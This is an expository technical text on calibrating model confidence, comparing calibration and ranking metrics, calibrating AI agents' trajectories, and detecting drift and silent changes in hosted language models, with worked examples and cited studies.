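Temperature scaling corrects a confidence with a single number $T$, the temperature, which the developer chooses to give the best fit on labelled data. For an answer that is either right or wrong, it divides the log-odds by $T$:

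$$\ln\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

With $T = 2$, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and one of 0.99 becomes 0.91. A temperature above 1 pulls every confidence towards 0.5 but never past it, so the ranking of answers by confidence stays the same. With more than two classes, that ranking can change. The six-class predictions B and C in the previous section both had a top probability of 0.5, but a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.31 for B and 0.40 for C. A developer who builds the temperature into the model has adjusted the model, in the metrologist's sense, and needs to test it again on fresh data.

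The analogy with instrument calibration is weaker for the reference standard. A certified weight has a known mass, but a confidence of 0.9 has a reference value only for a group of answers, because each answer is either right or wrong. Label errors are also seldom negligible. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when it states 0.95, and a grader reverses the correct verdict on one answer in ten. The test then counts only $0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 86\%$ of these answers as right, so a perfectly calibrated model looks overconfident by nine percentage points.

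A calibration also applies only under the conditions in which it was made. A scale's certificate might cover loads up to 5 kg, and anyone can check whether a bag of flour is within that range. It is much harder to tell whether a new image or request resembles the ones in a test set. The Scottish land-cover model was more overconfident in 2021 than in 2020, so a correction fitted to the 2020 data would have been too small for 2021.

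### Four scores for stated confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises a reliability diagram in one number. The analyst sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_1, \ldots, B_M$ by confidence, compares the share of right answers in each bin with the mean confidence, and averages the absolute gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

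The Brier score and log loss need no bins, because they compare each confidence $c_i$ directly with the outcome $y_i$:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{Log\ loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i \ln c_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\bigr].$$

The Brier score and log loss are both proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. They differ most on confident mistakes. A wrong answer at confidence 0.99 adds 0.98 to the Brier sum and 4.6 to the log-loss sum, and a wrong answer at confidence 1 makes the log loss infinite.

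AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them leaves it unchanged.

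Suppose a company uses a model to read application forms, half of them typed and half handwritten. The model reads all the typed forms correctly and 80% of the handwritten ones. If it states a confidence of 0.9 for every form, all the forms fall into one bin with a mean confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.9, so the calibration error is zero. Yet the model is underconfident by ten percentage points on typed forms and overconfident by ten on handwritten ones. Someone who relied on the stated confidence would expect 100 mistakes in 1,000 handwritten forms and would get 200.

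The table compares this model with two others that read the same forms equally well but state different confidences.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for every form | 0 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 for typed forms, 0.8 for handwritten | 0 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| 0.6 for typed forms, 0.4 for handwritten | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The first model always states 0.9, which is also its base rate, the overall share of forms it reads correctly. Any model that always states its base rate is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which forms to check. The third model has a large calibration error, but its confidence separates correctly read forms from misread ones as well as the second model's does.

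The Brier score combines both properties. It equals a calibration term, minus a term for how far the groups' success rates lie from the base rate, plus a term for task difficulty. The three models score $0 - 0 + 0.09$, $0 - 0.01 + 0.09$ and $0.16 - 0.01 + 0.09$. Because the last term depends on the task, a Brier score of 0.09 can be poor on one test and excellent on another.

### Bins and sample size

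Calibration error depends on how the analyst draws the bins. Suppose a fourth model states a confidence of 0.8 for typed forms and 1.0 for handwritten ones, but its accuracy is 1.0 on typed forms and 0.8 on handwritten ones. With a separate bin for each confidence value, its calibration error is 0.2. With one bin from 0.8 to 1.0, the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.9, so the error is zero. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey with its own experiments, that the number of bins can change which method ranks best. The choice between bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of answers can have the same effect.

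Small samples inflate measured calibration error. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers with a confidence of 0.8, the share that are right will typically differ from 0.8 by about 0.1, which adds to the measured error. With 1,000 answers in the bin, the typical difference is about 0.01. Because the formula uses absolute gaps, chance differences in opposite directions do not cancel across bins. The same model can therefore look worse when tested on 100 answers than on 10,000. Narrower bins are less likely to hide opposite errors, but each contains fewer answers, so a report needs to give the binning rule and sample size along with the error.

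### The case for ranking instead of calibration

In *U-Trustworthy Models*, Vashistha and Farahi (2024) argue that calibration is the wrong basis for trust. Drawing on philosophical accounts in which a person trusts something to do a particular task, they treat competence at that task as the minimum requirement. Their tasks are yes-or-no decisions in which the user acts if a model's score exceeds a threshold. A utility function gives the value of each combination of decision and outcome. A model is "U-trustworthy" if no other model achieves a higher expected utility for any utility function in a given class, with the best threshold chosen for each function.

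The true probability of the outcome given the inputs always meets this standard. Vashistha and Farahi prove that any score that ranks cases in the same order as the true probability also meets it. For example, if the best rule is to act when the true probability exceeds 0.9, some threshold on the other score selects the same cases. Calibration is therefore unnecessary for these decisions, and their simulations of 400 datasets of 15,000 cases each show that it is also insufficient. A calibrated classifier achieved less utility than a miscalibrated one that ranked the cases correctly, although the calibrated one had better calibration error, Brier score and accuracy. They recommend AUROC as the measure of trustworthiness.

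The form-reading models support this argument. Suppose accepting a correct reading saves one minute, accepting a wrong one loses nine, and sending the form to a clerk neither saves nor loses time. Accepting a form then saves time on average if the probability of a correct reading is above $9/(9+1) = 0.9$. With the calibrated model that always states 0.9, the company can only accept every form or none, and it saves no time either way. With the badly calibrated third model, it can accept only the forms that score above 0.5, which are the typed ones, and save 50 minutes per 100 forms.

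However, someone first has to find that threshold of 0.5. With the second model, the company can calculate the threshold from the times involved and apply it directly. If the time lost to a wrong reading falls to three minutes, the threshold becomes 0.75, and it is worth accepting the handwritten forms as well. A company with the third model needs labelled forms to discover that a score of 0.4 means an 80% chance of a correct reading. Finding the threshold for every possible amount of lost time is equivalent to drawing the calibration curve.

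The theorem is also limited to decisions with a threshold, as Vashistha and Farahi acknowledge. Other uses need the probability itself. For example, the carbon estimate in the previous section multiplied each class's probability by a quantity of carbon, so scores that were correctly ordered but miscalibrated would have given a wrong total. A company that estimates how many clerks it needs has the same problem.

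AUROC is a weaker guide than the theorem may suggest, because the theorem concerns perfect ranking. When two models rank imperfectly, the one with the higher AUROC can still be worse at the threshold a particular user needs. A single AUROC value is also hard to interpret. The second form-reading model's confidence matches its true accuracy on each type of form, yet its AUROC is only 0.78, because the type of form doesn't show which handwritten ones it will misread.

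Calibration and the ranking of answers by confidence both matter when a model may decline to answer because its confidence is low. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on such models, Rabanser (2025) finds that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors. He also shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide errors or deny service while its accuracy stays high, and his defence includes a calibration audit. For example, a lender could make a model state low confidence for applicants the lender wants to turn away. A calibration test on those applicants would reveal that the model was right more often than its stated confidence implied.

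Neither property guarantees that two retrained versions of a model will agree about an individual case.

### What an agent's confidence refers to

A classifier's confidence clearly refers to whether the predicted class is correct, but an agent's confidence can refer to several events. Suppose a customer-service agent looks up an order and states a confidence of 0.95. This could be the probability that it has found the right order, that the customer will end up with the right refund, or that it is following a sound procedure. The agent could reach the correct outcome through an unsound procedure, for example by skipping the identity check and happening to refund the right person.

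Testing calibration requires labels for the event being predicted. Final outcomes are often easy to label, but whether a single step succeeded can depend on what happens later. Lin and colleagues show that calibrated confidence in each step does not ensure calibrated confidence in the outcome. They describe a two-step agent whose steps both succeed if the same fair coin flip lands heads. A confidence of 0.5 in each step is perfectly calibrated, but multiplying the two gives 0.25, while the whole task succeeds half the time. If the first step instead needs heads and the second needs tails, each confidence is still perfectly calibrated, but the task never succeeds.

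A correct forecast of the final outcome is not enough to decide whether to stop an agent. An agent about to open the wrong file and one about to email the wrong customer may be equally likely to fail, but the email is harder to undo. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the expected result of stepping in with the expected result of letting the agent continue. Vashistha and Farahi moved away from calibration because of the same concern with decisions, but here the user needs to know the effect of an intervention as well as the risk.

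### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) describes Holistic Trajectory Calibration, a method developed by researchers at Salesforce. It uses the record of an agent's whole run, or trajectory, to estimate the probability that the agent's final answer is correct.

The method starts from the probabilities that the language model assigned to tokens, the short pieces of text it generates, at every step. This excludes models whose suppliers do not release token probabilities. A program then condenses the record into 48 numbers, called features:

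- 19 describe how confidence changes over the run, such as the difference between the first and last steps.
- 14 describe the first and last steps themselves, such as how unevenly confidence is spread over the tokens.
- 10 describe stability, such as the average volatility of token confidence within a step.
- 5 describe the shape of the run, such as the number of steps and the average number of tokens per step.

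By the definitions in the paper, four of the 48 are duplicates under other names, which leaves 44 distinct features.

The next step is to label past runs as successes or failures. Zhang and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to compare each final answer with the reference answer. They then fitted a logistic model, which multiplies the features $\mathbf{x}$ by weights $\mathbf{w}$, adds a constant $b$ and converts the sum into a probability:

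$$C = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)}}.$$

One version keeps all the features and penalises large weights. The reduced version uses a penalty that sets many weights to zero, leaving between 5 and 23 features on average, depending on the benchmark. A model this simple suits the small datasets, which had at most 500 runs each. On SimpleQA, with 100 to 400 runs, its errors were lower and steadier than those of neural networks and other more flexible methods.

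The table gives the reduced version's results on all eight benchmarks. For four of them, the last column gives the calibration error of the average token confidence in the last step alone, for comparison.

| Benchmark | Content | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | ECE from last step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Factual questions | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 | 0.101 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that draw on several documents | 0.082 | 0.182 | 0.729 | – |
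| StrategyQA | Questions with unstated reasoning steps | 0.055 | 0.136 | 0.665 | – |
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 0.048 | 0.070 | 0.816 | – |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 | 0.424 |
| MMLU-Pro | Demanding questions in many subjects | 0.059 | 0.117 | 0.749 | – |
| HLE | Questions that are hard for experts | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 | 0.686 |
| GAIA | Assistant tasks with several tools | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 | 0.382 |

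The new method's advantage is less even against a corrected baseline. Temperature scaling reduced the last-step error on SimpleQA to 0.071, almost the same as the new method's 0.068. The new method still had a clearly better Brier score (0.140 against 0.178) and AUROC (0.752 against 0.698) on SimpleQA, so the additional features mainly improved discrimination.

The calibration error of 0.031 on HLE is the least informative, although it looks the most impressive. The other scores on this benchmark suggest that the agent got roughly one question in ten right. A constant forecast of 10% would then have a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of 0.09, the same as the method's. Temperature scaling had an error of 0.436 on HLE, but this was a weak comparison because temperature scaling cannot move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. This leaves a gap of at least 0.4 for an agent that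 is confident and nearly always wrong. The logistic model can lower all its forecasts through the constant $b$.

The labels also limit the precision of these figures. The judge model disagreed with human experts on 5% to 10% of a sample. Most calibration errors in the table are no larger than that, so small differences between methods could come from the judge.

Zhang and colleagues found that the most useful features varied with the task. On GPQA they came mostly from the first and last steps, while on SimpleQA they were spread over several groups. In a pooled dataset of 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks, all 48 features gave an AUROC of 0.843, and the five features that count steps and tokens gave 0.783 alone. Part of this performance may come from differences between runs that reveal which benchmark they belong to, because the benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty. Within single benchmarks,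 the AUROC of the reduced version ranged from 0.64 to 0.82.

With this method, calibrators fitted to one benchmark transferred well to some benchmarks and poorly to others. A calibrator fitted to SimpleQA had an error of 0.070 on HotpotQA, slightly lower than that of one fitted to HotpotQA itself. On GPQA, its error was 0.304, compared with 0.102 for a calibrator fitted to GPQA. A calibrator fitted to MMLU-Pro had an error of 0.028 on StrategyQA but 0.504 on HLE.

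Zhang and colleagues fitted a general calibrator to seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA, which they had held out. The general calibrator had a calibration error of 0.118, compared with 0.142 for one fitted directly to GAIA. The direct calibrator had a better Brier score (0.233 against 0.245) and AUROC (0.686 against 0.647). The test used only 165 GAIA tasks. If the forecasts were spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would still show an error of about 0.08 by chance, so the difference of 0.024 is weak evidence for the general calibrator.

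The features describe the process, but the labels record only whether the final answer was right, so the method does not estimate whether the agent followed a sound procedure. Because it also needs the complete run, in its present form it can help decide whether to accept an answer but cannot warn of problems while the agent is working.

### Checking forecasts during a run

Lin and colleagues sorted 120 papers on uncertainty by its source, the method for estimating or using it, and the stage of the agent's work. They list five sources that call for different responses, so a single confidence score does not show which response is right. If an instruction is ambiguous, the agent should ask the user. If the model lacks knowledge, the agent should search or hand the task to a person. Unreliable tools need verification. Errors that build up over several steps may require a new plan or a return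 to an earlier state. When several agents agree because they share a mistake, the system needs to weigh their claims and keep dissenting views.

Methods for estimating a model's confidence include asking it for a number, comparing several sampled answers, and tracking uncertainty from step to step. The most common combination, in 18 papers, applied sampling to document retrieval. Another 15 papers tracked uncertainty through multi-step reasoning. Lin and colleagues found no shared set of agent runs from different fields for comparing methods under one protocol.

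Their own protocol asks the agent at every step for the probability that the whole task will succeed. They pair each forecast with the final outcome and apply the usual calibration formula to all the pairs, which gives the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, or TC-ECE. Because early and late errors can cancel in this total, they also calculate a signed gap for each step $t$:

$$g(t) = \text{mean forecast at step } t - \text{share of runs reaching step } t \text{ that succeed}.$$

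A positive gap means overconfidence. The protocol also requires a proper scoring rule and AUROC. It estimates uncertainty by resampling whole runs, because forecasts from the same run share a single outcome and so are not independent.

The forecasts must also beat a baseline that uses only the number of steps so far. The run's total length would be an unfair baseline because nobody knows it until the run ends, and it partly reveals the result. In one experiment, 77% of runs that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. For the same reason, a live monitor cannot use the length features in Holistic Trajectory Calibration, although they are legitimate for judging a completed run.

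Lin and colleagues tested the protocol on four models. Two answered the same 300 HotpotQA questions with at most six steps each. The other two worked in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a chore.

| Model and task | Success rate | TC-ECE | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | 0.125 | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | 0.248 | +0.25 | +0.61 |
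| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | 0.209 | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | 0.650 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four agents became more overconfident as their runs went on, though the late figure for Gemini is based on only 13 forecasts. This is partly because successful runs in ALFWorld tend to finish early. The runs still going at step 40 are mostly failures, so an agent that repeats its initial forecast becomes overconfident. Gemini was more accurate than Qwen on the same questions but had twice the calibration error.

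A pooled correction did not remove this pattern. For Qwen on HotpotQA, Lin and colleagues fitted a curve that maps stated forecasts to observed success rates without changing the forecasts' order. The TC-ECE fell from 0.125 to 0.028, but the late overconfidence was almost unchanged. For Llama, the same correction brought the error below 0.001 by replacing nearly every forecast with the base rate. The corrected forecasts had an AUROC of 0.498, so they were calibrated but useless, like those in the form-reading example.

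The stated forecasts did not consistently separate successful runs from failing ones better than the step count did. On HotpotQA, Qwen's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.591 against 0.562 for the step count, a difference too small to establish with 300 runs. Gemini's forecasts ranked HotpotQA runs better than the step count, which did no better than chance. On ALFWorld, the step count was far better, with an AUROC of 0.755 against 0.533 for Qwen's forecasts and 0.768 against 0.293 for Llama's. An AUROC of 0.293 means that Llama usually gave higher forecasts at checkpoints of failing runs than at those of successful ones, so a supervisor relying on its forecasts would have done worse than one who ignored them.

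The ALFWorld agents also stated their confidence in each action, and on average they were underconfident at every stage. Late in a run, Qwen's confidence in its actions was 31 points too low, while its forecast for the whole task was 42 points too high. Testing the calibration of one kind of confidence therefore does not replace testing the other. The average underconfidence also did not help detect mistakes, because both models gave their first wrong action a confidence of about 0.85.

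The long runs came from small open models, and the only frontier model was tested on short tasks, so these errors may differ in size for current agents on long tasks. Lin and colleagues also did not test Holistic Trajectory Calibration, so its late-run behaviour under this protocol is unknown.

Labelled runs improved calibration much more than discrimination. On HotpotQA, the fitted methods had a lower calibration error than Qwen's raw forecasts in about three-quarters of comparisons when given 25 labelled runs, and almost always when given 200. The AUROC of the step-count baseline stayed near 0.56 however many labelled runs it used, because more data cannot add information that the step count lacks.

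## Drift over time and stability across retraining

A calibration describes a model, its inputs and a test at one point in time, and any of these can change later. When a score falls, the people who rely on it need to know what changed so they can choose the right repair.

### Four changes with the same effect on a score

The company in the previous section used a model that read every typed form correctly and 80% of the handwritten ones. With equal numbers of each, its error rate was 10%. Suppose the company now measures 14%. At least four changes could have produced that figure:

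- The inputs changed. The share of handwritten forms rose from 50% to 70%, and the model reads each kind as well as before.
- The relation between input and label changed. The company now takes "03/04" to mean 3 April instead of 4 March, so 4 in every 100 forms that the model used to get right count as wrong.
- The model changed. The supplier replaced it with a version that reads only 72% of the handwritten forms correctly.
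- The measuring instrument changed. A new grader reverses the correct verdict on one form in 20.

Machine-learning researchers often call the first two concept drift or dataset shift. The joint distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ is $P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$. New inputs change $P(X)$, and a new date rule changes $P(Y \mid X)$. Retraining could help in both cases, but if the grader is at fault, retraining on its labels would build its mistakes into the model.

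### Check standards and audit sets

Laboratories regularly remeasure a stable object, called a check standard, to tell whether a change in their readings comes from the instrument or from the things they measure. Suppose a baker's scale suddenly shows loaves weighing 20 g more than usual. If a steel weight that has always read 500 g on that scale still does, the loaves have become heavier. If it now reads 520 g, the scale has shifted. The baker doesn't need to know the steel weight's exact mass, only that it is stable.

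An audit set, a fixed collection of items with known answers, can help detect drift in a model that customers query on a supplier's servers through an API. Because the items stay the same, a change in the score points to a change in the model or the test. To separate the two, evaluators can store the model's earlier answers and have the grader mark them again. Those answers haven't changed, so any difference in the verdicts comes from the grader.

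| What changed | Error rate on live forms | Error rate on the audit set | New verdicts on stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Rises | Same | Same |
| Relation between input and label | Rises | Same until someone updates the labels | Same until someone updates the labels |
| Model | Rises | Rises | Same |
| Grader | Rises | Rises | Different |

To tell the first two rows apart, the company can compare error rates for typed and handwritten forms separately. If the error rate for each kind is unchanged, the mix of forms explains the rise. Otherwise, the company can relabel a sample of old forms under the current rules to see whether the right answers have changed.

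*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) sets out a protocol for researchers who use language models to classify business texts. Under the protocol, researchers record the supplier, the model's name, version and date, and the numerical precision and hardware if they control them. They rerun the audit set whenever any of these details changes, and they pause or go back to the old version if reliability drops materially. The audit set can include items whose superficial cues point to the wrong answer.

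Reusing the same items also makes small changes easier to detect, as with the agent that repeated the same 100 tasks. The evidence comes from the answers that changed. Suppose that after an update, 12 answers out of 200 go from right to wrong and 4 go from wrong to right, so the error rate rises by four percentage points. If the 16 changes were equally likely to go either way, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{16} = 4$. The observed difference of 8 is two standard deviations from zero, which is borderline evidence of a change.

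A language model can also give different answers to the same item when nobody has changed anything. Camuffo and colleagues sent one question to GPT-4o 100 times, and the probability it assigned to one of the two answers ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. The range stayed this wide even at a temperature of zero, which is supposed to remove random choice. Running the audit set several times before an update therefore shows how many answers change without one.

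### Tests on inputs and errors

Tests for input drift compare recent inputs with a reference sample. They need no labels, so they can run immediately. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), industrial monitoring tools typically use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous quantities and the Population Stability Index for categories.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two samples. With $n$ items in each sample, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 0.136 for 200 items and 0.0136 for 20,000. With enough data, the test therefore flags differences too small to matter. The Population Stability Index measures the size of a shift from shares $p_i$ to shares $q_i$:

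$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

Neither test on inputs shows whether a shift is harmful. For example, the index is 0.17 whether the share of handwritten forms or the share of typed forms rises from 50% to 70%, even though the error rate falls from 10% to 6% when the share of typed forms rises.

Once labels are available, a control chart can track the errors themselves. Suppose another model has a target error rate of 5%, and its owner checks 200 items a week. The standard deviation of the weekly rate is $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95/200}$, or 1.54 percentage points. The usual alarm limit is three standard deviations above the target, about 9.6%. This works well for detecting sudden large jumps, but it tests each week separately, so a smaller lasting rise can go unnoticed for months.

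A cumulative sum (CUSUM) carries the evidence forward from week to week:

$$S(t) = \max\bigl(0,\; S(t-1) + x(t) - \text{target} - k\bigr).$$

Here $x(t)$ is the error rate in week $t$, and the allowance $k$ keeps small fluctuations from adding up. Owners commonly set $k$ to half the rise they want to detect. To detect a rise from 5% to 8%, the owner sets $k$ to 1.5 percentage points, so only the part of each week's rate above 6.5% adds to the sum $S$. The alarm sounds when $S$ exceeds 5 percentage points.

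| Week | Error rate | Error rate minus 6.5 | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 6% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 8% | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 9% | +2.5 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 8% | +1.5 | 5.5 |

The cumulative sum signals in week five, while no single week comes near enough to 9.6% to trigger the control chart.

### False alarms, late labels and dependent data

If the true error rate stays at 5% and the items are independent, the control chart gives a false alarm in about one week in 375. The cumulative sum gives one roughly every 1,500 weeks. If the rate rises to 7% and stays there, the cumulative sum takes about nine weeks on average to signal, compared with about fourteen for the chart. Lowering the alarm threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. A company that runs 100 independent control charts can expect a false alarm about every four weeks.

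Labels often arrive late. If the company learns the correct reading of a form only when a customer complains four weeks later, the week-five alarm comes in week nine. Complaints also miss any mistakes that nobody noticed. The company can have people label a small random sample each week and use the tests on inputs as an earlier but indirect warning.

Dependence between items makes the limits too narrow. Suppose the 200 weekly items come from 20 customers with ten items each, and any two results for the same customer have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the weekly error rate is then $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$ times larger, and the standard deviation is 3.0 points instead of 1.54. Even if the true error rate stays at 5%, the weekly rate exceeds the 9.6% limit in about one week in 17. It is safer to base the limits on the observed scatter of weekly rates over a long stable period, although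 they are only as reliable as the evidence that the period was stable.

### Ageing sensors and silent updates

Jourdan, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments*, tested how drift in real data affects classifiers. They used 36 months of recordings from an industrial test rig, in which 16 sensors responded to one of six gases. Earlier researchers had seen one kind of classifier get worse over time on the same recordings. Jourdan and colleagues trained seven kinds on a random half of the data from the first 10 months and tested them on the following 26 months. Accuracy fell sharply for all seven. The classifiers' confidence was well calibrated on the unused half of the early data but much worse calibrated on the later data.

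The calibration of the random forest, which averages many decision trees, worsened least. Its confidence fell along with its accuracy, so a drop in average confidence could serve as a warning before labels arrive. The data reflect both sensor ageing and outside influences, so the results do not show how much each contributed. Every run was a check standard because the experimenters knew which gas was in the rig, information that a factory relying on such a classifier usually lacks.

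Recent evidence concerns large models that suppliers host and can change without notice. A well-known 2023 comparison of ChatGPT versions by Chen, Zaharia and Zou shows that updates can alter behaviour. It does not show that suppliers make updates silently, although some later papers suggest it does. *The Dice Roll Method* cites it for changes that came without a new version name, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that the versions were explicitly different.

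Chauvin and colleagues looked for silent changes directly. They sent the single letter "x" to a model and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to possible next tokens. These values fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages over two sets of requests:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\bigr|,$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the average log probability of token $i$. To find out whether $S$ is larger than chance would produce, a permutation test pools all the requests, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a gap at least as large.

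In experiments on small open models, the method could detect a single step of additional training. Its overall AUROC was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test of 100 algebra questions, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Its larger advantage was cost, since hourly checks for a year at GPT-4.1 prices cost $0.14, compared with $332 for the algebra test.

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular supplier, every hour for more than four months. Over the 42.8 endpoint-years of data, testing every hour at the 5% level would give nearly 19,000 false alarms if no model had changed. They therefore reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This left 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint-year. Thirty-four of these involved models whose weights are public, for which users might expect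 more stability. There were no suspected changes at the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

There was no independent record to confirm the 37. Two suppliers declined to give details, and two did not reply. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software.

Only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for detecting changes to a model using only the text it returns. The method uses prompts for which two tokens tie as the most likely next token. At a temperature of zero, the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, so the model then returns the same token every time.

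The team checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public change log of Together AI, a hosting company, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter model to a different 14-billion-parameter one. Each check took three samples from each of up to five prompts. Even when two tokens remain equally likely, all three samples return the same token one time in four, so testing a single prompt would give frequent false alarms. The team therefore averaged over the prompts and counted only changes that lasted at least four days.

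Eight changes in 23 days correspond to about 2.4 per endpoint-year, well above the 0.86 in the earlier study. The two studies used different endpoints and criteria, so the higher rate is not evidence that silent changes are becoming more common. Neither study measured whether the changes made the models better or worse.

The harm from a serving fault can be hard to measure. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025. One fault sent requests to wrongly configured servers. It affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first and, after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, 16% in the worst hour. If a misdirected request was 30 percentage points more likely to fail, the average failure rate would have risen at first by only 0.24 points, which an audit set of 200 items could not detect.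 At the peak it would have risen by 4.8 points.

The failures were also unevenly spread, because a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Some users had repeated problems while others had none, so their reports seemed contradictory. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the faults partly because the evaluations were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems customers use.

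### How often to retest

Camuffo and colleagues recommend retesting after every known change and at regular intervals, such as quarterly, in long studies. Quarterly checks suit slow drift but can miss short faults. Another of Anthropic's faults in 2025, which inserted wrong characters into some answers, lasted eight days, and a quarterly check would have had about a 9% chance of falling within that period.

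The interval between checks also affects how many extra mistakes accumulate before anyone notices a change. Suppose the form-reading company processes 10,000 forms a week and its error rate rises by four percentage points at a random time. If the next test detects the change, the company makes an average of 2,600 extra mistakes over 6.5 weeks with quarterly checks, compared with 200 over half a week with weekly checks.

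The token methods cost so little that a company could run them hourly, and run the more expensive audit set when they raise an alarm. The audit set would also need its own schedule, because a supplier could recognise the monitoring prompts and keep its answers to them consistent while changing its answers to other prompts.

### Whether retrained models measure the same quantity

Retraining is a common response to drift, but a new model can differ from the old one even if its accuracy is the same. Two yes-or-no classifiers that are each wrong in 10% of cases may disagree on from 0% to 20% of cases. Stability across retraining means versions that should be interchangeable give the same results.

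Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, defines this property for models that people use as measuring instruments. An admissible realisation is a variation of the procedure, such as another training run, data sample or instrument, that people intend to measure the same quantity and accept as a legitimate alternative. If the aim is to measure air temperature, a model that estimates the temperature of a surface is not admissible. A measurement is stable if any two admissible realisations $m_1$ and $m_2$ agree on every observation $o$ in every context $c$ in which the quantity keeps its meaning:

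$$m_1(\phi_1(o), c) \approx m_2(\phi_2(o), c).$$

Each $\phi$ turns the observation into its model's inputs, which may differ between models. The symbol $\approx$ allows for harmless changes of scale, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit. The definition sets no tolerance, so users must decide how much disagreement to accept. Stability differs from robustness, which means that a single model's results stay similar when its inputs or surroundings change.

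Žliobaitė used a public set of air-quality readings to compare two linear models that estimated temperature from four inputs each. Both models used relative and absolute humidity. Model A also used sensors aimed at carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, while model B used sensors aimed at hydrocarbons and nitrogen dioxide. She trained both on the first 60% of the readings, skipped the next 20% and tested them on the last 20%.

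The models had similar mean squared errors in training and testing. Similar shares of the true temperatures fell inside their prediction intervals at nine confidence levels from 10% to 90%, and their errors grew similarly at eight levels of added noise. Yet the difference between their estimates for the same test readings varied systematically with the true temperature. The paper charts these results but does not give the errors or the disagreement in degrees.

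A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose one thermometer reads 2 °C too high on hot days and 2 °C too low on cold days, while another does the opposite. If hot and cold days are equally common, both have the same average error and the same spread of errors, but they differ by 4 °C every day. In general, if the models' root-mean-square errors are $E_A$ and $E_B$ and the correlation between their errors, measured around zero, is $r$, their root-mean-square disagreement $D$ is given by

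$$D^2 = E_A^2 + E_B^2 - 2r\,E_A E_B.$$

If both errors are 2 °C, the disagreement is zero when $r = 1$, 2.8 °C when $r = 0$ and 4 °C when $r = -1$. Standard accuracy tests report $E_A$ and $E_B$ but not $r$.

By the same formula, $D$ can never exceed $E_A + E_B$, so stability is not entirely independent of the standard criteria, although Žliobaitė describes it that way. If two thermometers are each off by 0.1 °C on average, their readings cannot differ by more than 0.2 °C on average. Disagreement is therefore most concerning where errors are large, or where they cannot be measured because nobody has the true values.

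The experiment is also a narrow basis for a general conclusion. It compares one pair of models on one split of one dataset. The published code discards every row with a missing value, and one reference column in the public dataset is about 90% empty, so fewer than 1,000 of roughly 9,400 hourly readings remain. Fewer than 200 of those are in the test set.

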